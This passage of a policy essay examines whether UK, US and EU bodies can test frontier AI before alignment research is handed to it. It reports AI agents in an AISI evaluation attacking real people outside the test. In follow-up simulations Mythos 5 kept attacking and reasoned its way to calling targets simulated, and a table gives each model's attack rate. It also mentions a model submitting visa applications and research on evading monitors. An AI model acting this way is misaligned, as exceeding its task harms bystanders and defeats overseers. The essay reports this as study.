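- It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and didn't anticipate that they would turn it on real people.
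- It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually does when it wants to measure a model's full ability.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, three days before the general security monitoring caught it.
- In some runs the instructions were wrong, and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. In others the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions.
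- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It had two reasons to watch the agents more closely. In April it had reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out AISI's name despite countermeasures. Its finding about widespread cheating in cyber evaluations came out on 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began. Neither finding showed that a model would target strangers.

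I think these failures cast some doubt on AISI's ability to judge models, not just on its security, because the last item on the list is a mistake about alignment. AISI explains that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. It relied on the models to behave without them, and two didn't. A government approving a handoff would be relying on models in the same way, with more at stake.

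Anthropic took a similar risk in its own cybersecurity tests, and took months to notice one of the incidents that followed. So the July incident shows that AISI can misjudge a frontier model, but not that the developer would have judged it better.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account in August, it notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten controls on internet access, add real-time monitoring, and review how it designs tests.

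According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had made those changes by 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. The pause left Britain without some of its most demanding cyber tests for about two months, and in September alone OpenAI and Anthropic released several new frontier models. A government that relied on a single testing body to approve handoffs would have had to wait or decide without it.

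### The tests that followed

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and this is probably its most impressive alignment work so far. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the situation in a simulation, so nothing the models did could reach the real internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

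The investigators also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the target was real. Mythos 5 used them most. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model continue. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the investigators suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task shapes what the model concludes. They admit that the evidence for this is fairly indirect.

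To find out whether the problem went beyond one incident, they built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model attempted the final step of an attack on someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Attempted the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
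| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

GPT-5.5's low score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. But evaluation awareness may partly explain the newer Anthropic models' improvement.

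AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, at a rate of 32% compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, however, says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across its own alignment evaluations.

OpenAI's statement and AISI's result could both be right. OpenAI's statement covers many kinds of test, while AISI looked at one kind of situation with the cyber filters off, and a model can improve on average but get worse in a particular case. AISI's result also has a large caveat. In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation.

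On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI's evaluation illustrates this. AISI examined a kind of failure it had reason to worry about after July, and found something readers wouldn't have guessed from OpenAI's overall summary. Findings like this are the main benefit of a second tester, which doesn't have to be more skilled than the first to produce them.

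AISI has never claimed that it could certify a system as safe, and in 2024 it considered the science too young for that. Its view had changed little by 2026, when The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported its warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If a company asked AISI today to approve a handoff, AISI would probably have to say that the evidence is insufficient, which is also a technical judgment and one it seems competent to make.

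### Losing access

In September 2026 AISI's main problem was getting hold of models to test. At the start of the month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time the company had bypassed AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Only American organisations could use the model at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that week.

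The second case involved new models from both companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

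On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (cited by Reuters in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan).

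AISI seems to have regained the access it lost. Its investigation of the July incident included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and AISI could read the models' full reasoning and run them without cyber filters. In November it also tested Mythos 5.2 before release.

The same AISI researchers, with the same tools, could test Astra at the beginning of September but couldn't test Opus 5.5 before its release three weeks later because they lacked access. This doesn't reflect on their skill, so people are wrong to cite the episode as proof that governments can't judge AI.

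A British law might not be enough to guarantee AISI access to models. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in the UK, but a company could hand alignment research to a model without selling it. If the US government told the company not to cooperate, the company would probably disobey the British government. AISI's skill is therefore much more useful if the US government either shares access or has testers of its own.

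Judging a handoff would also take more than early access to a new model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks helped cause Mythos 5's behaviour, but they couldn't confirm this because they lacked the relevant experimental data and information about the training. Anthropic's researchers could investigate this directly, and more skill at AISI wouldn't make up for the missing information.

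Voluntary agreements can sometimes give AISI deeper access to a company. In July 2026, AISI described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. This is much closer to the conditions under which AI would be trusted with alignment research than a test of a finished product is. AISI could do this work because the companies gave it access, and they can refuse its next request.

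## What testing capacity do the United States and the European Union have?

The US government tests AI systems through CAISSI, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Unlike Britain, the US doesn't depend on another country for access to AI models, because the leading AI companies are mostly American. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

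The European Union has more legal authority over AI testing than the United States, but less of a track record. Its AI Office can demand access to frontier models and fine companies that refuse, though it has had those powers only since August 2026.

### What CAISSI can do

CAISI has slightly more money this year than its regular budget provides. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts its funding at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million federal loan to spend over two years. Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

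Transformer reports that many people rate the small staff among the best technical talent in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work on models at OpenAI. With a leading alignment researcher in government, Eric Schmidt's remark that nobody there could get AI right is hard to defend.

CAISI also has access to models, but only by agreement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's website, lists voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the three newest agreements without explanation, but sources told Transformer in July that the testing was continuing.

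Transformer notes that the companies' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. It is unclear from the documents whether CAISSI is worse at finding vulnerabilities, has too few people, or passed on its findings privately.

Its public work has mostly concerned Chinese models and misuse. It found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July, it and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, and found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

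In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI through a partnership announced 20 months earlier. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically right about half the time. The best was right about 67% of the time. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

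These tests are useful, but they don't check whether a model would quietly do bad research for the people relying on it. CAISI may study that question without publishing the results, and with Christiano on the staff, someone there has very likely thought about it.

### Who CAISSI answers to

In April the White House removed CAISSI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that nobody gave a reason. In August the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary, citing public reporting that the White House forced out both men. The director of NIST has also run CAISSI since Fall resigned.

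Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June about a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it publish as far as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. The halt wasn't total, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study these and, as appropriate, publish what it found.

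Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could then alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. The leadership changes make that fear more reasonable, because testers who saw one director leave after four days and the next after three months have some reason to be careful about what they put in a report.

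Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The events of June give this argument some weight, because they suggest that an independent office can still be ignored. CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It describes a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

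Both arguments could be right. The White House could listen more closely to CAISSI and also suppress findings it doesn't like. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public and sets national safety standards. A politician who wants to overrule a published crash test has to do so publicly. If CAISSI could publish its findings whatever the White House thought of them, an informal reporting line would matter much less.

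### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out how the federal government is to examine frontier models. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a secret set of tests of how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
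2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
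5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

Developers' participation is voluntary at every stage. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST but doesn't mention CAISI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final limit of 30 days looks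 more like a compromise than an estimate of how long good tests take.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors. The NSA has people who understand hacking, but if they set the wrong threshold, every later decision would be based on that mistake, and outside researchers couldn't point it out because they don't know what the threshold is.

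### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and an official said they had met the deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official added that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

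On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview.

After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US government reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project about documents on the AI testing framework. It then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

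Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, making the scores much less meaningful. Scale's head of policy gave FedScoop the same reason for keeping DualChem's data private. But Scale did tell the public what DualChem measures, how many questions it has and how the models scored. The government could publish comparable information, along with its rules for choosing trusted partners, without revealing the questions.

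### What a hacking test leaves out

Hacking ability matters in deciding whether to hand alignment research to an AI system, because a system that can break into well-defended computers could also tamper with the software that monitors it. A low score on a hacking test would therefore be somewhat reassuring. But nobody would hand alignment research to a system with weak technical skills, and almost any system good enough for the job would probably score highly, whether or not it was trustworthy.

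In AISI's simulations after the July incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1. A test of hacking ability could give both models nearly the same score, because it measures whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. A government deciding whether to trust a model with alignment research needs to know what the model does when nobody has told it to attack.

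The timing doesn't suit a handoff either. The 30 days of access come before a release to trusted partners, and a company using its model only internally might never make such a release. The order lets the company consult the government about a model still under development, but doing so is voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, covered AI safety, including alignment with human values. The new order concentrates on security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. That choice determines what agencies test, and they could comply fully and still learn almost nothing about whether a model is trustworthy.

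### Legal power elsewhere in Washington

CAISI can't order a company to do anything, but other parts of the US government can. In June, an export control order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. So the US government can block or delay a frontier model without a new law when senior officials want to.

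It is less clear whether export controls could stop a company from handing alignment research over to AI. They restrict the transfer of technology abroad or to foreign nationals, so an American company could still use its own model at home with American staff. Losing their foreign researchers would badly disrupt most AI companies, but it wouldn't ban them from automating alignment research.

In September, Trump also asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the Associated Press reports that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes a group he had already set up. The group's name follows an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, which presumably also explains CAISSI's new name.

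In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. The Force responded by requiring AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. It called this a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

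Such reports would still help a government judge a handoff, but someone has to read them alongside what the company says about the same model. CAISI would be the natural body to do that.

### The EU AI Office

In May 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced plans for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists, and five units, one of them for AI safety. It is unknown how many of the staff can evaluate a frontier model. The Office also has other work, such as promoting the use of AI in Europe. *A five-step roadmap* counts the EU among 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up bodies to test AI models.

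The Office has also sought outside technical help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. One contract covered the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

Its legal powers come from the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, and the Office does the work. It can:

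- demand documents and information from the developer
- evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or it suspects a systemic risk
- require access for that purpose, including to source code
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, but did not propose changing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how well the Office can use them.

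European law comes closer to addressing a handoff than the American order does. The Act's preamble lists several relevant systemic risks that models could pose, including control problems related to alignment and models copying themselves or training other models. The Commission's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, including loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers do the initial assessment themselves, so the Office's main task is to judge its quality.

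The Act has a limitation similar to the one in the American order. It mostly applies to models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely internally, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. A company that kept its automated alignment researcher in-house could try to rely on either exception. The Commission could answer that a system which aligns the company's next commercial model is essential to a product, and that a model with commercial uses isn't solely for research. These answers seem good, but a dispute about them could easily continue until after the company had handed alignment research over to the system.

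### The three bodies compared

| | United States (CAISSI) | European Union (AI Office) | United Kingdom (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Unknown for testing | About eight times CAISSI's |
| Staff | Exact number unknown, less than a third of AISI's | Plan in 2024 for more than 140, number of testers unknown | Exact number unknown |
| Legal power | None of its own, though the Commerce Department can impose export controls | Can demand information, evaluate models and restrict them, and the Commission can fine developers | None |
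| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Compulsory for models on the EU market | Voluntary, with an interruption in September 2026 |
| Tests alignment? | Unknown, public work covers misuse and security | Developers must assess loss of control, the Office's own tests are unknown | Yes |

The US government is best placed to get access to the models, the EU has the clearest legal powers, and Britain has the best record of testing. Testing would be much stronger if one government had all three advantages. The EU can compel companies to cooperate but has hardly begun testing, and Britain, which has shown the most skill at alignment testing, has no such power.

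### Lack of skill or political choice?

Most of CAISI's problems come from political decisions. The White House removed a director whom Transformer describes as highly respected, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing reports that its staff were evidently able to write. The president gave the main testing job to agencies that specialise in cybersecurity and finance. Officials could have made different decisions without knowing more about AI.

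Funding is also a political choice, though more people share responsibility for it. In an April letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a group of House members urged Congress to raise funding for NIST and the centre. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. One draft bill would authorise $100 million. Lawmakers tried to move a separate bill closer to that amount, but a House spending rule capped it at $20 million. These sums are small for the federal government, so the United States can afford competent testers.

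NIST has also continued to build tests. In July it announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

But bad political choices can leave the government short of skilled people. Researchers who could earn far more at an AI company will notice that Burns lasted four days, apparently in part because of where he had worked before. Many of the people best able to judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's models have worked at one of those companies. The government has good reasons to manage their conflicts of interest, but if it disqualifies them just for having worked there, it will exclude much of the talent it needs. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has already lost staff.

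The EU's case is harder to interpret, and it is too early to judge. European lawmakers have already made the political choice to give the Office strong powers, so if it uses them badly, a shortage of skilled testers becomes a more likely explanation.

Part of the weakness is that no one, inside or outside government, has an accepted test for whether a model can be trusted with alignment research, so the NSA could not run one even if its director wanted to. Hacking tests are attractive partly because it is clear whether the model got into the target system. More money for CAISI would fund research on a test of trustworthiness but wouldn't immediately produce one.

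Someone who accepts all this could still object that if a testing body can lose its director over a feud with one company, nobody can count on it when a handoff comes, however talented its staff are. This objection is better than Schmidt's, but it is a different one, about whether politicians will leave competent people alone. The remedies are legal protection and stable funding. Such disruption is also not inevitable. AISI has kept testing frontier models through a change of governing party, with a much larger budget than CAISI and no more legal power.

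## Can governments decide quickly enough?

Even a testing body with skilled staff, enough money and protection from politicians would be no use if it reached its verdict after the company had acted. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He wasn't arguing for leaving governments out, and by November he had outlined a law himself.

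Governments can decide a case under an existing law much faster than they can pass a new one, though, and they can issue an emergency order faster still.

### Three speeds

Writing rules usually takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Two of those years were a deliberate phase-in, which lawmakers could have made shorter. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations, which were still under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

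Lawmakers can act much faster when they are frightened. On 20 September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the president signed the law on 3 October, even though the House of Representatives had voted down an earlier version. The executive can also write rules without the legislature. Executive Order 14409 gave American agencies 60 days to produce their AI testing framework, though companies don't have to take part.

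Deciding a single case takes weeks or months. Large American companies that want to merge usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and the government can extend the wait by demanding more information. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a new drug within about a year of receiving the application, or eight months if the drug has priority. SecureBio needed less than three weeks for its biology tests of the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra, though judging a handoff would involve much more than those tests.

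Emergency orders take hours or days to issue. In June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline within days of an official test of one of them. The models then stayed offline for 18 days, so undoing an order can take longer than issuing it.

A government can't decide a case quickly if no law requires the company to submit it. The EU has a law that comes close to requiring this for a handoff, apart from the gaps for internal models described earlier, but the United States has nothing similar. The claim that governments can't decide quickly enough is therefore strongest as a criticism of their failure to pass such laws already.

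### How far AI moves in the meantime

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and a model counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

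If that pace continues, the length grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 after *t* months.

| Delay | Growth in task length | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| Two years | About 100 times | About 2,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 2,700 hours is about 16 months of work. AI improves only slightly during a 30-day review, but a legislature that takes two years to pass a law is writing it for AI systems that nobody has seen yet.

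The two-year figure is also much less certain. METR originally estimated that the length was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow 64 times in two years instead of 100, but still about 1.2 times in 30 days. Growth could also speed up. In a separate assessment, METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

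None of this measures risk. A model that can do tasks three times as long isn't three times as dangerous, and it may be less dangerous if its developer has trained it better. Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations far less often than the older Mythos 5. Risk could also rise faster than task length, for example if a model gained one new ability that let it defeat its monitors.

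The measure is also a weak test of judgment. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research involves a lot of this kind of work. METR's trend could therefore continue for another year without producing a system fit for a handoff, which would give governments more time than the table suggests.

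There is also a simpler reason not to draw strong conclusions from the table. A model doesn't change while officials test it, as long as the company leaves it alone, so findings from the first day of a 30-day review still apply on the last. The delay does weaken the company's position relative to its rivals.

### Lead time

A developer's lead time is how long it can delay before its nearest rival catches up. Redwood Research suggests that about a month of lead time might be enough after a good handoff, but a company with only that much would have none left after a 30-day review. Its AI systems would then have to rush their safety work, or a less careful developer could overtake the company.

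Redwood expects that nobody will know how much time the systems need, so the developer would have to guess how much of its lead to spend preparing the handoff and how much to leave for afterwards. Redwood would prefer ample time at every stage, and a convincing case for safety before anyone builds anything stronger, but considers this unlikely. It also thinks the AI systems could gain more time by coordinating with foreign rivals or advocating policies. Relying on AI systems to lobby a government after the handoff seems odd if that government is supposed to approve the handoff in the first place.

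Developers' leads seem to be longer than a month, at least some of the time. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. For a company three months ahead, a 30-day review would take up a third of the lead.

A review that applies to every American developer would not shrink the leader's lead over domestic rivals that comply. If the law makes each company wait 30 days at the same stage, a company three months behind the leader will still be three months behind after both have waited. The leader would lose ground only to foreign developers and to domestic ones that evade the rule, so the objection about lead time applies only to them.

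The company can also use the review period for its own testing. If it had already planned to spend a month testing the system before handing over any alignment research, and officials work alongside its researchers during that month, the review may delay the company very little.

### When the clock should start

A company can hand research over to a model it hasn't released, so a test triggered by release may start too late. Much can change in the meantime. For example, the lightly supervised share of Anthropic's research and development rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

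So the review would have to start with internal use, as Amodei proposed in November. In Parekh's summary of the idea, there would be a risk assessment every time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Companies can already treat internal use as a separate step. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic recently delayed a frontier model's full internal deployment and limited its use while strengthening its monitoring.

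Officials would need a way to know when a review was due. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outsiders can't currently see what goes on inside these companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A law could tie a review to the first two measures, for instance by requiring one before AI systems do more than half of a company's alignment research without a person checking the results. A company near that threshold would have an incentive to undercount this work to stay below it, so an outsider would have to check the figures too.

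### How to shorten a decision

The most useful thing a government can do early is decide what evidence it will want. Debate over that standard can take as long as necessary before a review begins, and officials can then spend the review comparing the company's evidence with it. Researchers don't yet agree on what would show that a system is fit for a handoff, but part of the standard doesn't depend on that agreement. A government could decide now that it will want training records, a version of the model without safeguards, and the results of tests by people the company doesn't employ.

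Continuous access would also help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, the first of which is to give outside evaluators a lasting place inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Evaluators who had watched a model's training would start the 30 days already knowing most of what newcomers would spend that time learning.

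The remaining choice is what happens if the government runs out of time. Under a default of "not yet", the company may not proceed until the government agrees. Drug companies and aircraft makers already work under this rule. Carlsmith, in an essay on slowing AI development, thinks that a company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards.

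With this default, slow officials don't leave the public unprotected, and the company has a strong reason to hand over its evidence early. The drawback is that officials have less reason to hurry, since they may be blamed for approving a disaster but are rarely blamed for delaying a benefit. American merger law addresses this by letting a deal go ahead if the government hasn't acted by a deadline. That would be reckless for a handoff, because the government might miss the deadline simply because the testers were overwhelmed. It seems safer to require officials to give a reasoned answer by a deadline and to let that answer be a refusal.

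### Slowing development itself

All of these measures are meant to help governments decide faster. A government could also slow AI development, and the heads of the leading companies now say they want something like this.

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a requirement that safety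 keep up with capability.

The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. CyberScoop reports that Amodei also considered limiting companies' computing power for AI research. He prefers blocking the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggests that Congress could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted. CAISSI would need far more than its current $10 million a year to do that well.

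Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day waiting period for itself. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) puts that delay at six weeks or more and takes the shorter waiting period as a sign of competitive pressure. Still, six weeks is longer than a 30-day government review, so a company that chooses to wait that long can't easily argue that the review would ruin it.

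Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for.

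Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a rougher calculation. A 14-day wait for each of six more generations of models would give people 84 days in total, even if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop developing more capable models whatever its competitors do.

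These are good objections to the waiting period as a way to gain years, but they matter less to the claim about speed. A 60-day wait before internal use would leave enough time for a review at the right point, and it would bind every company under the law. It wouldn't cover every part of a handoff, though, because it applies to research that makes models more capable. In Anthropic's version, safety work can use the new model immediately, so a company could put the model in charge of its alignment research on the first day. A law meant to control handoffs would have to cover alignment research explicitly, at least where people no longer check the work.

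### Pachocki's "common limits"

Waiting periods begin after a company has trained a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggests a way to set limits before then. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Its logarithm is the "loss" that developers watch during pretraining. Pachocki believes better prediction is the main source of new abilities, including ones nobody thought to test for.

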